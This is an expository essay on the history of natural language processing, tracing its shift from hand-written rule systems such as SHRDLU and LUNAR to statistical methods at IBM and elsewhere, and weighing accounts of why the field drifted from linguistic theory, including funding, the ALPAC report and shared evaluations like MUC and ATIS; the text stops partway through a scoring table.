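# The shift from knowledge-based to statistical AI and the place of linguistic theory in language research

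## Knowledge-based AI, statistical AI and linguistic theory

Natural language processing (NLP) is the building and study of computer systems that handle human language, for example by translating it, transcribing speech or answering typed questions. Many people call the same field computational linguistics. For several decades, most of its systems used grammar rules and facts that researchers wrote by hand, an approach called knowledge-based or symbolic AI. The field then turned to statistical AI, in which a system's behaviour comes from quantities that a program estimates from data, usually a corpus (a large collection of real text or speech). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Linguistics* (2014) dates the start of this shift to the late 1980s and its virtual completion to the end of 1995.

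Researchers still disagree about how the shift affected the relationship between natural language processing (NLP) and linguistics. Many think it drew NLP away from linguistic theory, linguists' explicit accounts of how languages are structured. Others attribute the distance to something else or doubt that it is large. The debate is hard to follow without knowing roughly what the older programs contained and what replaced those contents.

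### Inside a knowledge-based program

The best-known example is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's doctoral project at MIT. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes a user typing in English to a simulated robot with a hand and an eye, and a table of toy blocks shown on a display screen. The vocabulary was 200 words.

SHRDLU's grammar consisted of a few large programs, each of which searched the string of words for one basic unit of English, such as the clause or the noun group. The dictionary had two parts. One listed the grammatical features of each word (noun, plural, transitive and so on), and the other defined its meaning in a form the computer could run. Only root forms needed an entry, because a separate routine removed endings, reducing "littlest" to "little". The remaining material covered the size, shape, colour and position of each block,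 and general methods for carrying out tasks, such as clearing the top of a block before picking it up. Winograd counted about 22,500 units of computer memory for English grammar and meaning, 16,500 for the dictionary and the general facts about blocks, and only 2,500 for the layout of the scene.

The program used all of this together to interpret each sentence. When the user typed "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the grammar allowed two readings. Either the pyramid was already on the block and had to go in the box, or the block was in the box and the pyramid had to go on top of it. The first reading did not fit the scene, so the program rejected it and carried out the second.

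William Woods and colleagues at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman built LUNAR on a similar plan, but to answer questions about real data, NASA's chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes LUNAR's dictionary of about 3,500 words, grammar for a large part of English and table of 13,000 entries. LUNAR used the grammar to turn a question into a tree of its phrases, and a set of rules to turn the tree into a small program, which it ran on the table. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the table listed such rocks as "TYPEAS".

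At a demonstration in 1971, LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10% because of serious problems with grammar or interpretation. These figures somewhat overstate the system's ability, because they cover only questions about the contents of the table and leave out comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. Geologists never used the system regularly.

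SHRDLU and LUNAR worked because their worlds were small. Extending either one to newspapers or ordinary conversation meant writing a vast number of further rules and facts. Researchers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blamed it for much of their trouble moving to broader subjects.

### Inside a statistical system

A statistical system replaces much of the hand-written material with numbers. Its simplest form is the n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words just before it, using counts from a corpus. A bigram model looks back one word and a trigram model two. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the basic estimate as one count divided by another. For a trigram model it is:

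P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = C(w₁ w₂ w₃) / C(w₁ w₂)

Here C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the corpus, and P is the probability that the word w₃ comes next when the last two words were w₁ and w₂.

Their worked example is a bigram model of 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a computer guide to restaurants in Berkeley, California. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times in them and "want" follows it 827 times, so the model gives "want" a probability of about 0.33 after "i". It gives "eat" a probability of 0.28 after "to". The counts reflect the tendency of verbs to follow "to", although nobody wrote a rule for it. They also reflect a fact unrelated to grammar, that these users asked for Chinese food more often than English food.

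Even a very large corpus lacks most of the word sequences that a person might use, and a model that relied on raw counts would assign zero probability to every missing one. Designers avoid this by mixing the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter sequences, which occur more often.

Statistical systems can also contain grammar. Many have taken both their grammatical rules and the probabilities of those rules from a treebank, a corpus in which people have marked the grammatical structure of each sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a treebank can yield 10,000 or more rules, while a linguist aiming at economy would write a few hundred. It gives linguistics graduate students as an example of the people who mark the sentences. A system that gets its probabilities from a corpus is therefore statistical whether or not linguists contributed to it.

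Neural networks are the later form of statistical AI. They consist of layers of simple units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. Training changes the weights so that the network's predictions fit the data better. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so the network can use patterns learned from one word for similar words, which an n-gram model cannot do. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the text in a very large corpus.

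### What linguistic theory is for

Linguists study the structure of language at several levels: sound patterns (phonology), the make-up of words (morphology), the way words combine into phrases and sentences (syntax), and meaning (semantics). In a theory of any of these levels, they try to state the patterns explicitly and economically, and often to say what different languages have in common. Generative grammar, a tradition Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s, describes a language by rules or principles that generate its sentences.

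Winograd gives a toy grammar of this type. One rule forms a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase, another forms a noun phrase from a determiner and a noun, and a few more supply words such as "the", "giraffe", "apple" and "eats". The rules produce both "The giraffe eats the apple" and "The apple eats the giraffe". A linguist would not consider the second sentence a flaw in the grammar, since it is grammatical even though the event it describes is unlikely.

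A generative grammar is not meant to explain how probable a sentence is, or much of what people do when they talk. Generative linguists separate competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in speech, with its slips and hesitations. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that some critics use this distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistics, because they think the models capture only patterns of use. Formal grammars have also rarely covered a whole language, and they divide sentences sharply into good and bad, though people are often unsure how to judge them. Engineers need something more tolerant of errors for programs that must handle misspellings and run-on sentences.

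The early programs also followed different linguistic theories. LUNAR's grammar produced trees comparable to those in Chomsky's 1965 theory. SHRDLU used systemic grammar, Michael Halliday's account of the choices speakers make to convey meaning, and Winograd complained that most theories of the time treated syntax in isolation from meaning. A hand-written rule in a 1970s program was therefore not necessarily based on generative grammar, and the person who wrote it might have had a low opinion of that theory.

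### One sentence, two methods

After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word is either "is" or "are". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) uses a sentence of this kind to show that the form of an English verb depends on the structure of the sentence. The paper treats "cabinet" as a distraction that any correct method has to ignore.

A rule-based program groups "the keys to the cabinet" into a single noun phrase. It identifies "keys" as the head, the noun that the rest of the phrase modifies, and marks the whole phrase as plural. Its sentence rule requires the subject and verb to agree in number, so the program accepts "are" and rejects "is". "Cabinet" doesn't affect the verb because it is inside the smaller phrase "to the cabinet".

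Woods (2010) recalled in *The Right Tools* that in the simplest kind of grammar, each grammatical distinction doubles part of the rule set. One sentence rule becomes two to separate verbs that take an object from verbs that do not, and four once the grammar also separates singular from plural. To avoid this doubling, LUNAR's grammar recorded the number of the subject as a feature and checked it at the verb. The grammar was a diagram of states with permitted steps between them, and Woods found that about 50 states and 200 steps could account for quite a diverse range of English.

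A trigram model has no phrases and no heads. All it can use to fill the blank is the pair of words just before it, "the cabinet". The counts in this table are invented, purely to show the arithmetic:

| Sequence | Invented count | Probability after "the cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| the cabinet | 500 | |
| the cabinet is | 40 | 40/500 = 0.08 |
| the cabinet are | 2 | 2/500 = 0.004 |

By these figures, "is" is twenty times as probable as "are", so the model gets the sentence wrong. This happens because when a verb follows "the cabinet" in ordinary text, the cabinet is usually the subject. A five-gram model might do better if "keys to the cabinet" appeared often enough in the corpus, since its four words of context reach back to "keys". But in "the keys to the old oak cabinet", "keys" falls outside the window again. There is no limit in English on the number of words between a subject and its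 verb, and sequences become rarer in any corpus as they get longer.

The short window causes the failure. A program with a treebank grammar can keep track of the subject's head, and modern neural networks process whole sentences or paragraphs.

People make mistakes in subject-verb agreement too. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) cites 1991 experiments by Bock and Miller in which speakers often continued openings such as "the key to the cabinets" with "are". This is an error according to a grammar, but a model of how people actually speak ought to give it a reasonable probability. Whether a grammar or a usage model succeeds therefore depends on its purpose.

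### A short timeline

- 1950s: Claude Shannon's information theory, which appeared in 1948, treats messages as sequences of symbols with probabilities. Engineers, linguists and psychologists apply it to sequences of words, until Chomsky's objections turn many of them away.
- 1960s to 1980s: hand-written rules dominate. The ALPAC report leads to deep cuts in US funding for machine translation in 1966, and SHRDLU and LUNAR follow in the early 1970s.
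- About 1988 to 1995: statistical methods spread through the field, with IBM's work on speech and translation as a leading example.
- 2010s: neural networks take over. Word2Vec, a method of learning lists of numbers for words, appears in 2013, and the Transformer, the network design behind virtually all current language models, in 2017.
- Since about 2020: LLMs handle most language tasks, including many that once had their own specialised systems.

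The long rule-based period had two phases, which Sparck Jones (1994), in *Natural Language Processing*, divides at the late 1970s. In the first, ideas from AI about knowledge of the world guided research, and some researchers thought that the linguistics of the time had nothing to offer them. In the second, grammar and logic became more prominent, partly because linguists had by then developed kinds of grammar that suited computers. Language processing and linguistics had therefore already moved apart and closer again once before statistical methods arrived. The shift to those methods was much quicker, happening within a few years in the early 1990s according to Hirst in *Computational Linguistics*.

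### Four meanings of "split"

Someone who claims that NLP split from linguistics may have any of four separations in mind, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Separation in | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Ideas | New systems no longer use concepts from linguistic theory in their rules, their training data or their tests |
| People | Fewer researchers train in both fields, publish in both or go to both fields' conferences |
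| Departments | Computer science departments hire NLP staff with no background in linguistics, and their students stop taking linguistics courses |
| Citations | Papers in each field give a falling share of their references to the other |

Citations are the easiest to count, because the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, keeps a public archive of papers, the ACL Anthology. But citation counts can understate how much the research depends on linguistics. A paper whose program learns from a treebank relies on somebody's grammatical analysis of thousands of sentences, yet it may cite nothing from linguistics except the treebank. Shared methods can make the two fields seem more closely connected than they were. Corpus linguistics, the study of language through collections of text, grew rapidly in the 1990s alongside statistical NLP, but Hirst observes that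 the two remained largely separate.

### Four positions

The most familiar account is that statistics displaced linguistic theory because models that learned from corpora beat hand-written rules, and researchers no longer needed linguistics to build a good system. Other writers give more weight to funding and evaluation. They argue that sponsors wanted measurable progress and so paid for shared evaluations, in which many groups run their systems on the same task and data under the same scoring, and that this favoured statistical methods. Others think that linguists and AI researchers had already parted between the 1950s and the 1970s, so the statistical turn came too late to be the cause. Some deny that there was any lasting split. They hold that linguistics stayed in the field but its role changed from supplying the rules inside programs to supplying the annotated data and tests that researchers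 use to train and judge them.

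## The case that statistics displaced linguistic theory

During the 1970s and 1980s, computational and theoretical linguists worked closely together and were optimistic about what they could do for each other. On the view that statistics displaced theory, the success of statistical methods then separated the two groups again. NLP researchers kept some of the terms of linguistic theory but paid less and less attention to the theory itself.

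Participants usually call this a change from rationalist to empirical methods. Rationalist methods use hand-written rules, which researchers often worked out by introspection, while empirical methods learn from a corpus. Programs of both kinds may process a new sentence in much the same way and differ only in where their knowledge came from.

Church, who helped bring about the shift to statistical methods, later thought it had gone too far. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he recalls that he and his colleagues had only wanted "a seat at the table". In 1993 they started a small workshop on very large corpora to make room for work that was still unusual. It grew into the EMNLP conferences on empirical methods, and most of the differences between these and the ACL's main conference eventually disappeared. Church was glad to see the field come together, but wrote that "now there is no longer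 much room for anything else".

Some researchers who had favored symbolic methods changed their minds. Eugene Charniak, a computer scientist at Brown University, received the ACL's lifetime achievement award in 2011. According to Brown's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011), he said that he and many others had taken a "false track" in believing that the mathematics behind computational linguistics was logic, and therefore symbolic.

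### Why theory became less useful

The explanation starts with the supply of text. Church and Robert Mercer wrote in 1993 that the million-word Brown Corpus had seemed large only ten years earlier, while many research sites by then had hundreds of millions or even billions of words. Church's generation looked for something useful to do with this text and chose easier problems than their teachers had. The field had spent years on tasks that seemed to require general intelligence and on grammatical relations between distant words. Church and his colleagues worked instead on problems that depended mainly on neighbouring words, a choice he calls picking low-hanging fruit.

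An early example was part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a text as a noun, verb, article and so on. In 1988 Church published a statistical tagger that used text people had already labelled to count how often a word has each label and how often the labels occur next to one another. "Can", for instance, is usually a verb, but verbs rarely come straight after "the", so the counts make a noun more likely in "the can leaks". The program does not need to work out the structure of the sentence. By 1997 several methods could tag text with over 95% accuracy, close to what people achieve.

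Statistical systems had other practical advantages. A hand-written grammar may provide no analysis of a sentence its author did not foresee, whereas a statistical program can rank the possible analyses and choose the best. Its developers can also adapt it to a new subject by retraining it on new text instead of writing new rules.

Adding a correct piece of linguistics to such a system can make it worse. Church reports that attempts to handle unusual relations between distant words tend to "break more cases than they fix". Suppose that a program has to choose between "is" and "are" in 1,000 sentences, and that in 50 of them the subject falls outside a trigram model's window. The model fails on those 50 and gets the other 950 right. A new component that analyses the grammar of each sentence corrects 40 of the 50 failures, but it gets the structure wrong in 60 sentences that the model had handled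 correctly. The program now makes 70 mistakes instead of 50, even though the new component's agreement rule is correct.

A researcher in that position can often gain more from a larger corpus or a better way of estimating probabilities. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *signal symbol measure model*, the mandate of IBM's speech researchers was "There's no data like more data." The success of statistical methods with speech sounds encouraged people to apply them to word forms, then to syntax and, to some extent, to meaning. *Methods and Techniques of Processing*, by Ide, Chanod and colleagues, dates the conflict between symbolic and statistical methods to the 1960s for document retrieval, the 1970s for speech recognition and the 1990s for translation.

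Church also gives an example of what the field left out as a result. A common way to decide whether a comment is favourable is to divide each word's probability in favourable comments by its probability in unfavourable ones, then multiply the ratios. Church once had access to a collection of comments from AT&T's operators, labelled positive, negative or neutral. Comments containing loaded terms such as "Mickey Mouse" and "Rinky Dink" were rarely neutral, but they could be either positive or negative. The judges had marked a comment positive if the insult applied to a competitor and negative if it applied to AT&T.

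One ratio per word cannot represent this, because the effect of the insult depends on its target. The program would have to identify which noun the insult describes, which depends on syntax and meaning. According to Church, systems for this task and for document retrieval in 2011 mostly ignored such words and focused on nouns.

### Speech recognition at IBM

IBM's Continuous Speech Recognition group, which began in 1972, did more than any other to establish this way of working. Frederick Jelinek, who took charge of it at the end of that summer, had a doctorate in information theory. He had considered switching to linguistics after sitting in on Noam Chomsky's lectures at MIT, but his adviser objected. Jelinek (2009) writes in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM's managers expected the group to need linguists and lent it three from another department.

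The group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel, the basic problem of information theory. A speaker has a sentence s in mind, a microphone picks up a sound a, and the program has to work back from the sound to the sentence. It chooses the sentence with the highest value of:

P(a | s) × P(s)

The first number, P(a | s), is the probability of the sound if the speaker said s. The second is the probability that anyone would say s. Lee (2003), in *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, gives the example of "you like your mother" and "your lie cured mother". They sound similar, so P(a | s) differs little between them, but an English speaker is far more likely to say "you like your mother".

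A grammar could have supplied P(s), and the IBM researchers expected to use something like one. At first they had people read out sentences generated by a small artificial grammar, such as "Some matters survive never between those systems", so they knew the probability of every sentence. In about 1978 they moved on to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, so they needed a model of actual English. Jelinek thought it should have some relation to English grammar. Stan Petrick, one of the linguists on loan, had told the others not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did, and the group used trigrams at the suggestion of the computer scientist John Cocke.

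The researchers later tried to improve the trigram model by adding the parts of speech of the preceding words, which is about the most basic linguistic information there is. Jelinek reports that this did not help. Some more complex statistical models did help, but the group did not think the gain justified the added complexity, and Jelinek thought it even less justified once the internet provided enormous amounts of text.

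Lee credits the statistical speech systems of the 1970s and 1980s with substantial gains over knowledge-based ones. These gains are the best evidence that statistics displaced linguistic theory, because the two approaches competed directly on the same kind of task.

### Translation as a noisy channel

Jelinek's group began to work on translation in 1987 and kept the formula, changing only the letters. For a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of:

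P(e) × P(f | e)

This follows from Bayes' rule. The program looks for the English sentence e that is most probable given the French sentence f, and that probability, P(e | f), equals P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f). Because P(f) is the same for every candidate translation, the program can ignore it. Jelinek describes the method as pretending that the speaker thinks in English and that the French is a translation of the original thought.

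Suppose f is "J'ai faim" and the program is comparing two translations. The probabilities are invented and much larger than real ones would be.

| English candidate e | Probability of e | Probability of the French given e | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am hungry | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| I have hunger | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 |

"I have hunger" is the more literal translation of the French, so it has the higher figure in the third column. But English speakers seldom say it, so "I am hungry" is chosen.

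A typical rule-based translator would analyse the French with a French grammar, convert the result into an English structure or a representation of its meaning, and use an English grammar to produce the translation. In the IBM system, an English grammar could have supplied P(e) by separating real sentences from other strings of English words, and a theory of how French structures correspond to English ones could have supplied P(f | e). The group estimated both from text instead. For P(f | e), it used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages, to learn which English and French words tend to correspond. None of the researchers spoke French when they started, though four took a two-week course.

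In 1988 the group sent its first results to Coling, an international conference on computational linguistics. A reviewer who wanted to reject them wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science." *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*, by Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM, still appeared in the proceedings that year. Historians of the field have treated it and Church's tagger as the start of the shift. In 1993 Brown and three colleagues published a fuller account of the mathematics, including how to estimate the probabilities.

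Translation caused more argument than speech recognition had. Li explains the difference in a history of the subject, which Green (2026) reviews in *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*. Speech recognition researchers could excuse the lack of linguistics by saying that turning sound into words was an engineering problem, an excuse Li calls the "alibi of acoustics". Translation involved meaning, and computational linguistics had begun with it. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, describes the IBM system as built "in opposition to linguistics and artificial intelligence".

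Even a contributor to Knoblock (1996) who had favoured symbolic theories of language conceded that IBM and its imitators "did better than many expected". *can be aptly compared with challenges* (2008), a post on the blog *Earning My Turns*, says the committee behind the 1966 ALPAC report was badly wrong to expect progress to come mainly from detailed linguistic theories. It adds that statistical translation had created new demand for ways of analysing language, and that systems using statistical grammars were making progress. By then grammar had returned to successful systems, at least in statistical form.

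### Jelinek's remark about linguists

People who tell this story like to quote a remark by Jelinek, which has several versions. Church gives it as "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" and dates it to 1988. Moore's *Results from a survey of attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (2005) has "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist, the performance of our system goes up" and places it at a 1985 workshop on speech recognition. Phoneticians study the sounds of speech, so Moore's version is partly about a different speciality from the syntax and semantics usually discussed in this debate.

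The remark is also often attributed to a December 1988 workshop on evaluating language systems in Wayne, Pennsylvania, where Jelinek did speak. Palmer and Finin (1990), in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, list his presentation on evaluating syntactic parsers (programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences). Hammarström (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, doubted that the remark had ever been published. He remembered Jelinek referring to it in an award speech, apparently in connection with the early 1970s, saying "that is when I supposedly said what I supposedly said". Jelinek may have made the joke more than once.

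The printed text of Jelinek's 2009 award speech mentions no dismissals. The three linguists were on loan and returned to their own group around the time that the speech researchers switched to natural English. IBM also hired Jim and Janet Baker, who had built a successful statistical recogniser as graduate students. Even if performance did improve when the linguists left, their departure would be only one possible reason. The remark is good evidence of the mood in speech recognition, but it cannot show that linguistic knowledge harmed the system.

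Jelinek did not think highly of the trigram model either. Liberman (2010) recalls in *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* that Jelinek's favourite word for n-gram models was "moronic". Liberman took this as a sincere challenge to do better, from someone who had found it hard to do provably better. In 2004, when Jelinek received a prize for his work on language resources, he called his talk "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", partly to correct the impression that he disliked linguists.

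His group at IBM also kept looking for a way to use grammar. Its members were "sure" (the ironic quotation marks are Jelinek's) that a grammatical approach would beat n-grams, and in 1987 they commissioned a treebank from the University of Lancaster to learn a grammar from it statistically. They wanted a large treebank more than a perfect one, and they did not think they needed linguists to produce it. They preferred intelligent native speakers, believing that the errors would cancel out. The annotators were Lancaster housewives, led by someone who had dropped out of high school.

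### Practical success and linguistic explanation

Church says the motives for the revival were pragmatic. Text was available, the older ambitions had led to disappointment, and he and his colleagues argued that it was better to do something simple than nothing. People could act on these motives without believing that linguists were wrong about language.

One of Chomsky's arguments against simple statistical models illustrates the difference. In English, one clause can sit inside another with words on both sides, as in "The man who said that S is arriving today", where S stands for any clause. S can itself contain a clause embedded in the same way, and so on. Linguists call this centre-embedding. Chomsky proved that no finite-state method, meaning one with a fixed amount of memory, can handle centre-embedding of unlimited depth. N-gram models are finite-state, and so are the hidden Markov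 models IBM used for the sounds of words.

Church accepts the proof but notes that more than two or three levels of centre-embedding are hard to find in a corpus. An engineer therefore loses little by ignoring the problem. A linguist who wants the simplest description of English still has a reason to care about it, because a rule that allows any depth is probably simpler than one that stops at three. The success of trigrams is not evidence about which rule describes English better.

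Wilks (1993) makes a similar distinction while criticising IBM, and he resented the company's habit of calling everyone it opposed a "linguist". He separates linguistic theory in Chomsky's sense, which aims only to explain, from theories meant for building working systems, which must deal with testing, coverage, mistakes and non-standard language. A statistical system that beats a rule-based one has beaten a theory of the system-building kind. Whether it has also damaged an explanatory theory depends on how closely the rules followed that theory, and Wilks had never accepted Chomsky's.

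There may also have been little useful theory to displace. Palmer and Finin wrote, just as statistical methods were spreading, that developers soon ran into problems such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and that past linguistic analysis offered very little help with many of them. Linguists had more to offer on syntax, but little on how to analyse sentences efficiently. Developers had to do much of the theoretical work themselves. This supports the claim that theory contributed too little to working systems, but it also suggests that part of the problem existed before statistical methods began to compete with theory.

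According to Green's review, Li argues that IBM adopted its statistical methods before it had the data for them, and that this helped to create the demand for data. This reverses the familiar account, in which data became plentiful and researchers then found methods to exploit it. There was little computer-readable text in the 1970s. Li traces IBM's choice to its commercial interest in selling more powerful computers. This fits quite well with Jelinek's recollection that IBM took up speech recognition because it feared that customers would stop needing faster machines, and someone suggested that recognising speech would use a lot of computing power. Plentiful text therefore does not explain why IBM chose these methods, though it can still explain why they spread in the 1990s.

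The noisy-channel formula is compatible with linguistic theory, since P(e) can come from a grammar as well as from a table of word counts. Lee similarly argues that a better understanding of language structure can lead to better language models, and warns against concluding from the success of statistics that linguistics is irrelevant. The case for displacement therefore has to rest on what researchers chose to do. Many stopped using theory because, for the tasks they had picked, the benefit didn't justify the effort.

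### Church's pendulum

Church expected this to be temporary. He saw the field swing between empiricism and rationalism about every twenty years. Empiricists such as Shannon were prominent in the 1950s, rationalists such as Chomsky in the 1970s, and empiricists again in the 1990s, with the groups at IBM and AT&T Bell Labs. By this pattern, rationalism was due to return in the 2010s. He admits that the pattern is rough. One of his reviewers pointed out that it implies a peak of rationalism in the 1930s, when both sides were prominent.

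Church also made this forecast because short n-grams could capture only some of the facts about language, and his generation had already collected most of the easy ones. The next generation would need to know some linguistics to deal with the rest. For example, "politics" and "political" are stressed on different syllables, which changes the sound of the "t" and the "l". Speech recognisers in 2011 made little use of stress, but Church thought they eventually would use it. He also thought translation systems would use more and more syntax, especially for pairs such as English and Japanese with very different word orders.

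Ten years later, *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) reported that the next generation had rebelled as predicted, but had turned to neural networks instead of rationalism. Nearly all papers at the leading conferences now used machine learning. Many researchers preferred end-to-end systems, in which a single network learns the whole task from examples, without hand-designed intermediate steps. N-gram models were no longer central to the field, but linguistic theory had not regained that position.

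## The case that funding and evaluation drove the change

Church's explanation is that researchers chose easier problems because they had failed at the hard ones. A second explanation is that linguistic theory lost its place because it did not produce numbers for funders, whether or not it was right about language. By the mid-1980s, US government sponsors had lost patience with both machine translation and speech recognition, and they wanted progress they could measure. The scores of statistical systems rose a little every year. An improved theory of syntax could not be scored until somebody built it into a complete system, and even then it counted only if the system's total score went up.

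### The ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its support first. By 1964, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had paid for research on it for about a decade. That year, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. Its chairman was John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor.

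ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) puts ten years of government spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at about $20 million. The committee thought this poor value. The Air Force's system needed people to correct its output, and its translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words when outside contractors charged $33. Human translators were not scarce. The US Employment Service had about 500 registered translators looking for work and no requests in Washington for a full-time translator.

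The committee also showed how misleading a demonstration could be. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM had turned simple, selected Russian sentences into readable English, such as "TNT is produced from coal." Ten years later, a system much like Georgetown's translated an ordinary article on space biology and rendered the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets" in a list of laboratory animals. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

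The ALPAC report did recommend government support for computational linguistics "as science", including research on parsing, meaning and statistics. Competent linguists would judge proposals on their scientific worth, regardless of any benefit to translation. Pierce suggested four or five centres at $600,000 to $700,000 a year each, or $2.5 to $3 million in all. Reviewers had asked for the estimate because they feared that sponsors would otherwise treat the report as a reason to stop supporting computational linguistics as well.

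Sponsors acted mainly on the criticism. According to Hirst, they drastically cut funding for machine translation, and many projects ended in Europe and the Soviet Union as well as the United States. In 1968 the field's main society dropped "Machine Translation" from its name to avoid the stigma. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC: the (in)famous report*, notes that most funded research on language processing at the time was devoted to full-scale machine translation. The cuts therefore affected much of the field, including people whose real interest was grammar.

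The collapse was slower than the usual account suggests. Pangeanic, a translation company, notes on its blog that projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Still, the advice about linguistics had so little effect that Liberman (2010), in the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, could call it the less well-known half of the report.

### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

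In 1969 Pierce published a letter about speech recognition in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He thought that researchers were getting money through glamorous promises: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." In his view, the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody gained any clear knowledge from it. Pierce called such work "an experience, not an experiment". He also argued that no machine could type out general speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English, which implied that engineers should wait for the science.

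Bell Labs stopped its own research on speech recognition. Furui (2015), whose article borrows the letter's title, *Whither Speech Recognition?*, says the work resumed only after several years, under Itakura, a researcher sent by the Japanese company NTT. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. For the next decade or so, IBM worked on general dictation, but most other American groups either left the field or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising single words from one speaker.

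There was one large exception. Jelinek recalls that ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA), started a rival speech project in 1971. By the mid-1970s the agency was frustrated with the results.

Church believes that Pierce would have been deeply troubled by the later statistical systems and the field's reliance on pattern matching and numerical evaluation. As Church reads Pierce's letter, it contains two objections that better scores do not fully answer. Pierce distrusted percentages as well as demonstrations, because a system that got 95% of words right under favourable conditions could do far worse when the conditions changed. He also distrusted pattern matching, which he called "artful deception" and thought likely to succeed faster than science.

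### Money returns, with conditions

Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986. To protect it from Pierce's criticisms, Wayne built it around shared evaluations with automatic scoring. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends: A tribute to Charles Wayne*, calls this a "glamour-and-deceit-proof idea" and says that nobody could have funded any other sort of programme at the time, at least in America.

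AI in general then ran short of money. Church, following a chronology on Wikipedia, dates this "AI winter" to 1987–93. The market for Lisp machines, computers designed for the main programming language of AI, collapsed in 1987. A year later the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large military programme, cancelled its new spending on AI. Church thinks the winter made researchers more receptive to a method that promised reliable results. Wayne's programme began a year before the winter, so the winter cannot be the reason for DARPA's new conditions, but it better explains why researchers accepted them.

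Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, put part of the blame for the shortage on the researchers. Each funding proposal had promised more than the last, and at the end of each round the researchers declared the promised problems solved. Before Church wrote his 1988 paper on part-of-speech tagging, people told him that tagging and the rest of syntax were solved, and that he should work on pragmatics (how context affects what a speaker means) because nobody had declared success there yet. Church was nervous about presenting work on such a modest problem at the ACL conference, but the audience liked it because the program worked and could pass a credible test.

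### How MUC and ATIS worked

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) ran from 1987 to 1998. From the second conference, in 1989, they had the essential features of a shared evaluation. The task was to read short texts and fill in a form, called a template, about the events in them. The texts were military messages at first and short news items later. In 1991 and 1992 they were reports of terrorist attacks in Latin America, and the template had slots for details such as the type of attack, date, place, attackers and target.

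The organisers gave every group the same sample texts, along with templates that people had filled in correctly. Each group spent some months building a program by whatever method it liked. The organisers then released texts that none of the groups had seen. The groups ran their programs on these, and a scoring program compared the results with the correct templates. Finally, the groups met to see the scores and explain their systems, and only those that had submitted a system could attend. Hirst adds that some US government programmes required the researchers they funded to take part, and that a group with poor results could lose its funding.

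ATIS, the Air Travel Information System task, applied the same approach to spoken questions from 1990. Volunteers received a trip to plan and asked aloud about flights and fares, often believing they were talking to a finished system when a hidden person was helping to produce the answers. The organisers recorded and transcribed the questions, gave most of them to all the groups, and kept some back for the test. They prepared a correct answer to each test question from a database of flights. Given the spoken request "Show me the morning flights from Boston to Denver", a system looked up an answer in the same database and got credit if its list matched the prepared answer.

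Groups could take the test in parts, with separate scores for transcribing the words, answering from a written transcript, and going from sound to answer. Because the organisers compared answers, they did not need the groups to agree on a grammar or a way of representing meaning. This also meant that no group received credit for a good grammar in itself.

DARPA presented the ATIS results at workshops for speech and language researchers, two groups that had previously had little contact. In 1984, Bob Moore was sure that Fred Jelinek's approach was useless for language. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, he names DARPA's meetings among the places where he came to appreciate it.

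### What a score rewards

MUC used two measures from research on document retrieval. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system finds. A common way to combine them is the F-measure:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct templates for a few news reports contain 10 filled slots. System A, which matches simple word patterns, fills 8 slots and gets 6 right. System B works out the full grammar of each sentence and gives no answer when the analysis fails. It fills only 4 slots, all correctly.

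| System | Filled | Correct | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, word patterns | 8 | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.67 |
| B, full grammar | 4 | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.57 |
| A with a guessing rule | 10 | 7 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.70 |

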